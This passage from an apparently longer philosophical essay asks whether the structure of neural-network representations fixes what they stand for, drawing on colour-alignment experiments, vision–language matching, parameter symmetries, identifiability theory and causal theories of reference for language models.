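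Abdou and colleagues had to know which activation belonged to which colour term. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, matched colours without that information. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of 93 colours, given as hex codes, and collected ratings of the same colours from 426 people with typical colour vision. An algorithm then searched the unlabelled tables of dissimilarities for the pairing that made the distances in one table most like those in the other, and the researchers used the labels only to check the result.

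| Compared with the human ratings | Rank correlation, using labels | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Distances between amounts of red, green and blue | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Guessing would match about 1.1%. The correlation for CIELAB is almost as high as for GPT-4, yet the algorithm could match hardly anything using CIELAB. So a correlation between labelled tables, like the one Abdou and colleagues reported, is weak evidence that structure alone could determine the right pairing.

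The result for GPT-4 also bears on Locke's case. If some inversion left human similarity ratings unchanged, the inverted pairing would have fitted as well as the right one, and the algorithm could have found the right one only by chance. Human colour similarity therefore seems too asymmetric for an exact inversion. This won't persuade someone who thinks that the experiences themselves could differ while all their relations stayed the same. *Is My "red" Your "red"?* (Kawakita, 2024) used the same kind of method to compare groups of people, and claims only that typical observers share their red "from a structural perspective". A University of Tokyo press release quotes the team as saying that they can't draw conclusions about individual differences.

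Some networks may be closer to exact symmetry than people are. *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia* (2025) found that most of the AI models arranged colours with the mirror symmetry of a standard mathematical colour scheme, while recordings from human brains did not show it. A rival mapping that swaps each colour for its mirror image would therefore fit those models better than it fits a person.

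A language model can also adopt a rotated interpretation if it is given anchors. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. In another version, they rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model did equally well in both versions, with the right name among its top three answers 36% of the time. That score is not high, but the equal performance suggests that the model used the examples to work out how the colour space was oriented.

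### Almost symmetric

Exact symmetry is probably rare outside mathematics and engineering. Near-symmetry is much more common, and when the fit is imperfect it causes similar trouble.

Suppose that station R on the symmetric line is at kilometre 5.1. The line now has no nontrivial automorphism, so in principle the stations can be matched without an anchor. But reversing the line changes only four of the six distances, by 100 metres each. If those four distances in the vectors are each off by just 60 metres toward their reversed values, the reversed pairing fits better than the correct one. On the original five-station line, even exchanging the two closest stations, A and B, changes six distances by a kilometre each.

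Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan (2026), in *RankAlign*, prove a general bound of this kind. Let Z be a table of the relations among the items, and let E be the table of errors that remain under the correct pairing. If the best-fitting pairing differs from the correct one by a relabelling τ, then

‖Z − Z∘τ‖ ≤ 2‖E‖,

where Z∘τ is the relabelled table and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. So the best fit can be wrong only by a relabelling that changes the structure by no more than twice the size of the errors. For an exact automorphism the left side is zero, and even a perfect match cannot exclude it. Zhao and colleagues state the result for ranked similarities, but the same reasoning works for distances. Counting each pair of stations once, the reversal has size 0.2 on the line with R at kilometre 5.1, which guarantees the right answer only while the errors are smaller than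 0.1.

This may be why CIELAB did so badly with the colours. A correlation of 0.71 leaves a lot of error, and many relabellings of colour space, such as swapping two neighbouring greens, hardly change the correlation. Something similar happens with materials. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compares how people judge materials by sight with how they describe them. The two structures match for broad categories but not for individual items.

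More items usually help, because each one adds relations that a wrong pairing has to preserve. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, were among the first to show this for words and images. They built one set of vectors from text and another from records of which objects appear together in photographs. They sampled thousands of ways to pair the two sets, and measured how well each pairing fitted and how many concepts it matched correctly. The correlation between fit and accuracy was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30 and 0.98 with 300. They point out that two concepts would have no distinguishing structure.

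Even with many concepts, some mistakes reduce the fit only slightly. Exchanging two fruits, two birds or two musical instruments reduced it by 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for exchanging concepts from different categories, such as a fruit and an instrument. Roads and Love also found "misleading mappings", which contain errors but fit better than the correct pairing. Because they sampled pairings rather than searching for the best one, their correlations show only that more accurate pairings tend to fit better.

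### Identifying shuffled neurons

Francesco Lässig did search for the best pairing, in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*. The networks recognise handwritten digits and have ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to identify each one from a ten-by-ten table of the similarities among their incoming weights. The reference table was an average from five networks whose neurons were in a known order. For each of ten test networks, a program tried all 3,628,800 possible orders and chose the one whose table was closest to the reference.

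This identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. In networks with standard training it identified 38%, compared with 10% for guessing. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well, but the standard networks were more nearly symmetric. In those networks the correct order was only slightly better than many wrong ones, while in dropout networks it was clearly better.

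Lässig also repeated the test with smaller groups of neurons from the dropout networks. With two neurons, accuracy was exactly at chance, as it must be, because their single similarity is the same in either order. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as the groups grew. Lässig used only ten test networks, but the method also worked when the reference and test networks had hidden layers of different sizes.

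In another of Lässig's experiments, on where in the image each input neuron gets its pixel, a trained decoder predicted the pixel's distance from the centre with an R² of 0.84 for standard networks and 0.70 for dropout networks. But a square image has eight symmetries (rotations and reflections), and none of them changes a pixel's distance from the centre. The result therefore doesn't show whether the weights distinguish the top left corner from the bottom right.

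### Pictures and words

Lässig compared networks that had learned the same task. It is more surprising that researchers can match a network trained on pictures with another trained on text. In Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, the starting point is a set of classes such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes. For each class they averaged a vision model's activations over many photographs, and a language model's over several phrases. This gave a table X of relations among the picture classes and a table Y for the phrases. They then looked for the pairing π that minimises

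Σ ℓ(X_ij, Y_π(i)π(j)), summed over all i and j,

where ℓ measures the mismatch between two entries. This is a quadratic assignment problem. The cost of pairing the cat pictures with a phrase depends on which phrase the dog pictures have, so we can't choose the pairs one at a time. There is no known method that solves such problems quickly in general.

With ten classes, a computer can try every pairing. The best results came from DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without captions. Its classes matched those of a language model with 80% accuracy on one set of photographs and 100% on another with the same ten classes. The search has to be thorough, since two common methods that can get stuck on a merely good pairing scored 34% and 38% on a problem where the best pairing was entirely correct. In a further test, an algorithm grouped unsorted photographs by similarity, and the groups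 were then matched with phrases. This put up to 51.1% of the photographs in the right class, compared with 10% by guessing.

For larger problems, the paper uses sets of classes that the two models represent in similar ways, and finding those sets required the true pairing. The results show that such sets exist, but someone without labels would not know which classes to pick. The paper also mentions two other obstacles, symmetry and concepts such as "freedom of speech" that have no obvious picture.

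Later methods do much better. Zhao and colleagues matched 79% of a full set of 100 classes by replacing similarities with their ranks, where the earlier method matched 15%. But their vision model was CLIP, which had learned from captioned images, so the vision and language sides were not independent. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) fits a map between individual photographs and individual captions instead of classes, and none of the captions belonged to any of the photographs. With one pair of models, this raised accuracy on the ten-class problem without sorted photographs from 37.3% to 69.1%. The map was still coarse, and for a new photograph it ranked about 15% of the captions above the right one on average, where guessing would give 50%.

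Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, reduced that figure to 1% by pooling seven vision models and three text models before looking for the match. Matching the models one pair at a time had failed in 68 of 105 runs, and the pooled method never failed. It achieved this on everyday photographs, but did no better than chance at matching medical scans or molecules to their descriptions. In those cases, the maps it found fitted better than maps trained on the true pairs, so a more thorough search would not have helped.

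That is a serious problem for anyone who has no labels. Measures of how similar two spaces are predict whether matching will work, but computing them requires known pairs, as *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* points out. Yin and colleagues could flag their failures by checking whether other pairs of models supported the same matches, although the level of agreement that indicated success varied with the data.

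A few anchors make matching much more accurate. With up to 20 known pairs of photographs and captions, the method in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* made errors 14 to 28 times smaller than the best competing method did with the same pairs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a related study by Aho and colleagues, in which a program had to match two new words with two new images by comparing them with known pairs. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83. A target without symmetries needs no anchors in theory, so most of these pairs serve to compensate for noise.

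### Where the candidates come from

In each of these experiments, the researchers supplied the list of candidates. Lässig's list came from five networks whose neurons had labels. Without those networks, you couldn't tell from a test network's table that its neurons have anything to do with digits. Lässig thinks the context might be recoverable too, because a trained classifier could tell from the similarities, with 99.8% accuracy, whether a dropout network had learned digits or pictures of clothing. But that classifier had seen labelled examples of both and only had to choose between them. A decoder trained on many more kinds of network would choose from a longer list, but people would still have to supply that list.

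The same issue affects Roads and Love, who offer alignment as a way to meet Quine's challenge about "gavagai". Alignment could help a learner connect the word with pictures of rabbits rather than foxes, since rabbits and foxes relate differently to other concepts. But Quine's puzzle was about whether "gavagai" means rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Roads and Love used only single-word labels that occurred in both datasets, and these did not include rabbit parts. If they had, rabbit parts would have stood in much the same relations to fox parts and grass as rabbits do to foxes and grass.

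So a successful match shows where an item belongs within a structure that someone has already chosen. An algorithm would place each of the five vectors from the station example correctly whether it was matching them to the stations or to the years.

A structuralist can reply that this example is too small. Five distances could easily turn up in an unrelated subject, but a table of relations among thousands of concepts is so irregular that nothing else is likely to match it by accident. This seems right, so accidental rivals like the years should become scarce as the structure grows. But colours and the ways people use colour words have similar structures for a reason, and so do cats, photographs of cats and sentences about cats. Adding more concepts does not remove these rivals, and the matching experiments depend on them. If an algorithm can pair a vision model's states with a text model's,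 it is because the things in the photographs and the words in the sentences are arranged in much the same way. The better such matching works, the less structural fit can help decide whether a state represents cats or what people write about them.

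## Symmetries of weights and activations compared with indeterminacy of targets

When a target is symmetric, structural fit leaves open which vehicle stands for which item. Networks also have symmetries, since we can rewrite the weights of almost any network in a huge number of ways without changing its outputs. That the weights are indeterminate in this way doesn't imply that the network's content is, because what its states are about is a separate question from which numbers describe it internally.

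### Three ways to rewrite a network

Suppose the five-station line runs due east from A and gains a branch, with a new station F 4 km north of C. A small network receives a train's position, x km east and y km north of A, and outputs the length of track between the train and A. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(y), output = h₁ + h₂.

The ReLU function returns its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. When the train is at F, the activation vector is (3, 4) and the output is 7. The distances between the vectors for A, C and F are 3, 4 and 5, the same as the straight-line distances between the stations.

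*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a change to the weights that keeps the output the same for every input. The simplest is reordering the neurons in a hidden layer along with their connections. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, and the symmetry holds for any activation function, as long as every neuron in the layer uses the same one. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with observing this symmetry in 1990.

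We can also double the second neuron's incoming weight and halve its outgoing weight. The neuron's activation at F is then 8, and the output is 3 + 8/2 = 7 as before. This works because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), and any positive number could replace 2. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that this rescaling fails for activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which level off.

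| Network | Vector at C | Vector at F | Distance between them | Output at F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0) | (3, 4) | 4 | 7 |
| Neurons swapped | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 4 | 7 |
| Second neuron doubled | (3, 0) | (3, 8) | 8 | 7 |

Transformers have a further symmetry in their attention heads, which control how much each token draws on the others. A head computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and uses only their dot product q·k. If we multiply every query by an invertible matrix M and every key by the inverse transpose of M, the dot products stay the same. For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. If we double the first number in each query and halve the second, and do the opposite to the keys, q becomes (2, 1) and k becomes (1.5, 2), and their dot product is still 5. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that the symmetry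 is still exact when the head has bias terms.

Many language models also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position. This leaves far fewer symmetries, which *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) works out in full. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the only rotations that are still symmetries are those that rotate pairs of coordinates separately.

### New coordinates for the same targets

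These changes affect the vectors but not the stations. If f is an interpretation of the old vectors and g is the change of coordinates, then f∘g⁻¹ is an interpretation of the new vectors that assigns them the same targets. Every interpretation therefore has exactly one counterpart after the change. If the old vectors could stand for the stations of another railway with the same layout, so can the new ones. After the second neuron's activations are doubled, distances between vectors no longer match distances between stations, but this is equally true for both railways.

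A mirror rival, by contrast, changes which place each vector is paired with and leaves every weight and activation alone. It is easy to confuse with a symmetry when the change is a reversal. In a network with tanh neurons, for example, we can flip the sign of all the weights into and out of one neuron. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a symmetry. If the flip turns a vector (a, b) into (a, −b), the new vector can still stand for F, 4 km north of C. To get the mirror rival, we would keep (a, b) and pair it with a place 4 km south of C.

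A layer's n units can be ordered in n! ways, but it doesn't follow that the layer's content is indeterminate. Similarly, a street map printed sideways still represents the same town.

### What training determines

Training a network twice from different random starting weights won't produce the same weights. Identifiability theory studies how much of the learned representation the data and the training objective still determine. Its results specify the class of transformations by which two learned representations can differ.

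An early result for language models comes from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. In the models they consider, the probability of output y given input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). For a language model, f(x) is the last hidden layer's activation vector for the text so far, and g(y) is a weight vector for the possible next token y. Suppose two such models, each with M numbers in these vectors, always give the same probabilities. The proof then takes three steps:

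1. For any two tokens y₁ and y₂, both models give the same ratio of probabilities. The logarithm of this ratio is (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x), so this quantity is the same in both.
2. Choose M pairs of tokens whose difference vectors g(y₁) − g(y₂) are linearly independent in each model, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix, L for one model and L′ for the other. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
3. Because L′ᵀ is invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), with the same matrix for every x.

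The two last layers therefore differ only by an invertible linear map. Step 2 needs at least M + 1 possible outputs, which a language model's large vocabulary normally provides. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were closer to linear transformations of one another than earlier layers were.

The proof assumes that the two models' predictions are exactly equal. This assumption matters because Nielsen and colleagues found that two models can make very similar predictions, by the usual measure, and still have quite different last layers. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) discusses this finding.

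Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers. If two networks have the same outputs and both preserve distances from some layer to the output, then distances within that layer are the same in both. The layers can therefore differ only by a rigid transformation, a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts. Real networks distort distances. If the distortion is locally at most a factor of 1 + L, a rigid transformation matches the layers with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This bound shrinks slowly as distortion falls. The square root is about 0.46 for a distortion of 10% and still 0.14 for 1%. They admit that the condition on distances is hard to test. The condition also limits rescalings like the doubled neuron, because the next layer has to shrink distances in one direction to undo them.

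Their next result uses independent component analysis (ICA), a method that looks for axes along which the data vary independently. If trains' east and north positions vary independently, for example, ICA may recover those two axes even from a layer that mixes them. It can't recover the axes of a Gaussian cloud of points, which looks the same from every angle once all directions have equal spread. Nelson and colleagues prove that where ICA works, the only ambiguity left, up to a small error, is the order of the axes and which end of each is positive (a signed permutation).

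They tested this on pairs of models with the same design, trained separately on the same data. The errors below are average distances between matched activations, as a fraction of the diameter of the representation:

| Map between the two models | Pythia-160M (language) | ResNet-18 (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Best reordering | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| ICA | 0.202 | 0.312 |
| Best rigid map, with rescaling | 0.150 | 0.206 |
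| Best linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

The rigid and linear maps were fitted to activations that the two models produced for the same inputs, while ICA did not use that pairing. For the language models, ICA achieved only a quarter of the improvement that the best rigid map made over reordering. For masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, the share was nearly 60%. Signed permutations are therefore a good description of the remaining indeterminacy only when the theorem's conditions hold fairly well, and in Pythia most of the rotation was still unresolved.

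### Agreement between models and recovery of the truth

The word "identifiable" covers two different claims, which Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate. Relative identifiability means that two trained models have the same representation, up to the allowed transformations. Absolute identifiability means that a trained model recovers the true factors behind the data, again up to the allowed transformations. (Nelson and colleagues call these statistical and structural identifiability.)

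Roeder's theorem is about relative identifiability, which concerns how networks compare with one another, so it has no bearing on targets. Two networks could agree perfectly whether both represent stations or both represent what people write about stations. Even if every training run produced identical weights, each copy of the network would have the same rival candidates for what it represents. We therefore can't infer whether a network's content is determinate from whether its weights are.

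Absolute identifiability concerns targets because it relates the network to something outside it, but the theorems assume what that something is. Nelson and colleagues assume that independent, non-Gaussian factors produce the data through a smooth map that distorts distances only slightly. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Under these assumptions, if the reconstruction is perfect, independent component analysis (ICA) on the compressed layer nearly recovers the factors.

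The simplest example is a white square that slides across a black picture. Equal movements change equal numbers of pixels, so the map from positions to pictures preserves distances locally, up to a constant. The tests used a score for the extent to which each learned coordinate tracks a single factor. ICA raised this score from 0.34 to 0.79 on a synthetic dataset of simple shapes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on photographs of a real robot.

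Suppose the autoencoder is trained on photographs of a white tile on a shelf, taken with a fixed camera. The true factor could be the tile's position on the shelf or the white patch's position in the photograph. These vary together, so the theorem applies equally well to both. They are still whole-state rivals, since someone could move the camera without moving the tile. Whoever applies the theorem decides which to call the true factor. A reason to prefer the tile would have to come from outside the theorem, perhaps from how the tile affected the training data.

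*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses an electric circuit to illustrate a related problem. Sensors record data that depend on temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so two of the four quantities follow from the other two. A network that represents only temperature and current loses no information, and one that represents all four is also correct. Joshi and colleagues argue that we can't determine from the representation alone which description is appropriate.

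They also show that high scores can be misleading even when researchers know the true factors. One common score reached 0.97 for a code that mixed the factors, because the factors were strongly correlated. Another score was perfect for a code that had lost nine of ten factors.

### Which distances count

The two questions overlap when we ask which relations among the vehicles count as structure. A claim of structural fit usually concerns distances between activation vectors. Doubling the second neuron's activation changed the distance between the vectors for C and F from 4 to 8, so only one of the two networks matches the map, although both compute the same function.

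Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates they survive. Applied to the railway, this gives:

| Allowed changes | What they preserve | Consequence for the stations |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections, shifts | Distances | Nothing is lost |
| The same, with one overall rescaling | Angles, nearest neighbours, ratios of distances | Only the unit is lost |
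| Any invertible linear map, with shifts | Straight lines, ratios of distances along a line | The main line keeps its spacing, but the branch can have any length and angle |

The five vectors of the original station example lie on a straight line, so a linear map changes at most the unit. If training determines a layer only up to a linear map, almost nothing is lost in that example. More is lost with the branch line, because some combination of a linear map and a shift turns any triangle into any other. If only linear structure counts, all six ways of pairing the vectors for A, C and F with those stations fit the stations' real positions perfectly, without any carried-over relations. Only one pairing fits if distances count, because the distances 3, 4 and 5 are all different. Weakening the structure on the network's side therefore gives the target more automorphisms, and so more mirror rivals.

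Adding station B brings the number of pairings back to one, because A, B and C lie on a line with unequal gaps and F does not. But in a layer with M units, up to M + 1 points can usually be moved anywhere. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Simon Kornblith and others that a similarity measure that ignores all invertible linear maps generally can't distinguish two layers if they have at least as many units as there are inputs. The 18 colour terms in the study by Abdou and colleagues would be far too few for such a measure, since BERT's layers have hundreds of units.

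The doubling affects linear probes and representational similarity analysis differently. In the original network, a probe with weights (1, 1) gives the length of track. After the doubling, a probe with weights (1, ½) makes the same predictions, but the table of distances used in representational similarity analysis has changed. Researchers also sometimes measure the cosine of the angle between a probe's weights and a difference between activations. For the probe and the step from A to F, the cosine is 0.99 in the original network and 0.73 after the doubling. Yao and colleagues point out that probe weights and activation differences transform in opposite ways, so comparing them makes sense only once we have chosen a measure of distance.

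Distances can change much more than this while the function stays the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, chose weights for a small linear network so that its hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. They then rearranged the activations of a digit-recognition network with 1,024 hidden neurons into the shape of two elephants, without changing how the network classified any training image.

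Theiss and colleagues study ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They correlate a network's table of similarities among test inputs with a reference table, such as one from brain recordings. They prove that if no test input is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), we can bring the correlation with any reference table as close as we like to 1 or −1 without changing the function the network computes. For P inputs, this takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons more than the minimum, or 189 for 20 images. One method is to add neurons whose outgoing weights are zero, since they affect the similarities but not the output.

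The distances in trained networks need not be arbitrary, because many training methods penalise large weights. The doubled neuron gets a larger penalty than the original. If the incoming weight is α and the outgoing weight is 1/α, the sum of their squares is 2 for the original (α = 1) and 4.25 for the doubled neuron (α = 2). Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights leaves only one possible table of similarities. Braun and colleagues find a similar effect in linear networks that must be robust to random noise in their weights.

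The distances this selects need not match the map, though. Suppose the network has to compute a fare of 1 euro per kilometre on the main line and 2 euros per kilometre on the branch. The second neuron's weights now multiply to 2, and the sum of their squares is smallest when both are √2. The vectors for C and F are then about 5.7 apart, although the stations are 4 km apart. The distances depend on both the track and how much each neuron contributes to the fare.

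Someone could object that a trained network has one set of weights, and that its distances are facts about it whatever distances other weights would have produced. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that these are facts about that set of weights, not about the function the network computes. To claim anything more general, researchers would have to show that the distances are stable across training runs.

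Vehicles are the states of an actual network, so a structuralist might consider only facts about one set of weights. If one unit of distance still means 1 km, the doubled network then represents F as 8 km from C, even though it correctly outputs 3 km for C and 7 km for F. It seems more reasonable to take the halving in the next layer into account and say that the network represents the branch as 4 km long. The relation that matters is then one that later layers respond to, and the raw distance between activations is at best a proxy for it.

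## Causal links through training data

The relations among a network's states may fit the stations on a railway and the years 1900 to 1912 equally well, so they don't show which of the two the states represent. But if the network learned those relations from texts about the railway, then the railway helped to produce the states and the years did not. This suggests that the right interpretation pairs each state with the item that shaped it through the training data. Putnam's "just more theory" reply does not apply to this proposal, because it limits which pairings count instead of adding another relation to match.

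In the version of the station example with sensors along the track, the link was short. A language model trained only on text has no sensors, so its link to any place has to run through people. Take the city of Lyon:

1. People travel to Lyon and find that the fast train from Paris takes about two hours.
2. Some of them write this down in timetables, reviews and blog posts.
3. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number.
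4. During training, the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable.
5. When a later prompt mentions Lyon, the adjusted weights produce a certain activation vector.

If Lyon were 200 km further from Paris, people would have written about longer journeys, and the vector would probably be different. So the vector depends on the city indirectly, through several intermediate steps.

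Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object to the third step because tokens are often not the units that have a history of use. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". This seems a minor obstacle, since a letter about Lyon is still about Lyon after a fax machine breaks it into meaningless dots to send it.

### The octopus and the ants

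In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment against the idea that a system could learn meaning from text alone. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. The octopus manages small talk, but when the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that nobody can learn this relation from the form of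 language alone.

Current models would give the islander sensible advice, since their training texts contain a lot about bears. But good advice doesn't show what the octopus's states are about. Those states might be related to one another just as bears, sticks and coconuts are, and still fit any other domain with the same structure.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) consider a closely related argument, that language models receive only form and reference can't come from form. They reply that the forms a model receives have histories. Suppose some ants accidentally trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, while the ants haven't said anything about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano even if he has read only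 that one mistaken claim about him, and so his only real belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel. It refers to Peano because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This view is called externalism, since it makes reference depend on things outside the speaker's head.

Mandelkern and Linzen also use Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, speakers on the two planets have matching beliefs about what they call "water", yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. XYZ is in effect an other-domain rival to H₂O, and history determines which of them the word refers to. If the two planets produced identical texts, training could yield two models with identical weights, one shaped by H₂O and the other by XYZ. On the causal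 proposal, their vectors would have different targets, and inspecting the weights could not reveal the difference.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the way that Luke does. They don't claim to have proved that the words refer. In an earlier version of the paper (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023), they allowed that a model might belong to many communities at once, which could make its reference indeterminate, for example if it learned "football" from both British and American sports pages. Baggio and Murphy accept the argument for only a narrow class of expressions, and they doubt the externalist idea of reference behind it. In their view, people, rather than words, refer, and Luke's message differs from the ants' trail only in what it leads readers to assume about the sender.

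### Words and the states behind them

The word "Lyon" in a model's output could refer to Lyon even if none of the model's activations do. A recorded announcement that the train terminates at C refers to station C, although the machine that plays it has no map of the line. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) relies on the same distinction, arguing that a model's outputs can be meaningful because they belong to a language that already exists, whether or not its internal states have any content.

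So the case of Luke supports claims about vectors less than it first seems to. The mistaken sentence that Luke read has causal links to Gödel, whose theorem it reports, as well as to Peano. The name in it refers to Peano because people have passed the name on from one to another. Nobody passes on hidden vectors in this way, so something else has to determine which part of a vector's causal history it represents.

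Coelho Mollo and Millière do make the claim for internal states, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026). They set two conditions. The state must carry information about what it represents, perhaps through a long chain of intermediaries, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition gives the state a function, which depends on how the system uses it. In defense of indirect links, they note that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments. They admit that a language model's complete dependence on intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case. They also accept that history is indispensable, so if an untrained network had the same weights as a trained one by an extraordinary coincidence, its states would represent nothing.

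Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, replies that only organisms achieve grounding, through encounters with a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but can't create it. If that is right, no amount of text can make a vector refer to anything. It would still be useful to know whether a model's vectors depend on Lyon or on some other city, and tracing the causal chain is still the way to find out.

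Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, accept externalism but think its existing versions are too closely tailored to human speakers. Their example is SmartCredit, an invented network that gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550. Its designers trained it to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of past cases. With other training data, the same program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the theory of reference for such a system that gives interpreters the most knowledge.

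Knowledge is a better standard here than truth. Suppose five shops opened in 1900, 1901, 1903, 1907 and 1912. A researcher who read the station vectors as opening dates would have true beliefs about the shops, but only by luck, so they wouldn't be knowledge. They would be lucky because the shops had no influence on the vectors. The principle therefore seems to explain why causal links matter, but it doesn't replace them. It is also less helpful when two candidates lie on the causal chain. The bank could use the 550 to learn how likely Lucie is to repay a loan or what an old-fashioned assessor would have thought of her.

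### How far a few anchors go

Suppose a network learned about the five stations from passengers' messages, and each vector is the one it produces on reading a station's name. The years did not affect the training, so the causal proposal excludes them. It also excludes the shuffled rival that pairs vector 1 with C, because messages about A shaped vector 1. But it can exclude that rival only if the causal links connect individual vectors to individual stations, because "the railway caused the data" is equally true on the shuffled interpretation. On the symmetric line with stations P, Q, R and S, messages that name P shaped the vector at one end, which rules out the mirror rival.

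In this version every vector has its own anchor, so structure adds almost nothing to determining which station each vector represents. Structure matters more when few vectors have anchors. If the passengers name only A, vector 1 is the only vector with a causal link to one particular station. The other four vectors can be paired with the other four stations in 24 ways, and with carried-over distances all 24 fit perfectly. A second anchor reduces the number of possible pairings to 6, a third to 2, and a fourth to 1. If distance instead means distance in kilometres, only one pairing fits even without anchors, and an anchor is useful mainly as evidence that the vectors represent this railway and not something else.

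A few anchors therefore determine the rest only if something also determines the relation, and the training data can help with this too. The number of kilometres between two stations affected how long passengers sat on the train, and so what they wrote. A distance copied from the vectors had no effect on the passengers or their writing.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether language models that are given what a few terms in a domain refer to can work out the rest. They compare this to a hiker lost in the woods who learns which way is north and immediately knows which way is south. If someone points east and calls it north, the hiker will take west to be south, because the reasoning depends only on how the directions are related.

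They gave GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models prompts in which a direction appears as a grid of zeros containing a single 1. A 1 in the top right corner, for instance, goes with the answer "northeast". The examples in the prompt came from one part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the test grids came from another, such as south, west and southwest. In rotated worlds, they turned all the directions by the same angle. In random worlds, they attached the names to arbitrary positions. The experiment with rotated colours was part of the same study, and another part used spatial words such as "left" and "top", where the "rotation" was a swap of paired terms. GPT-3's three most probable answers included the right one this often:

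| Domain | Normal world | Rotated world | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial words | 64% | 65% | 21% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |

The scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". When only the first answer counted, GPT-3's scores for the compass were 30%, 29% and 8%. The GPT-2 models did little better than guessing.

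Like the ring of stations, the compass needs two anchors, because someone who knows only north could still swap east and west. GPT-3 had enough examples, such as north and east, to rule out this swap, so its mistakes came from its own limits.

*Representation in large language models* argues that a look-up table could hardly explain the equal scores in normal and rotated worlds, which seems right, because memorised colour codes would give wrong answers after a rotation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, goes further and takes the results to indicate that the structure learned from text is isomorphic to that of the real domain. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a model whose first answer about the compass was right 30% of the time. Even if the structures were isomorphic, that would not favour the real directions over rotated ones, since GPT-3 did just as well with rotated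 directions when the examples in the prompt determined which way was north.

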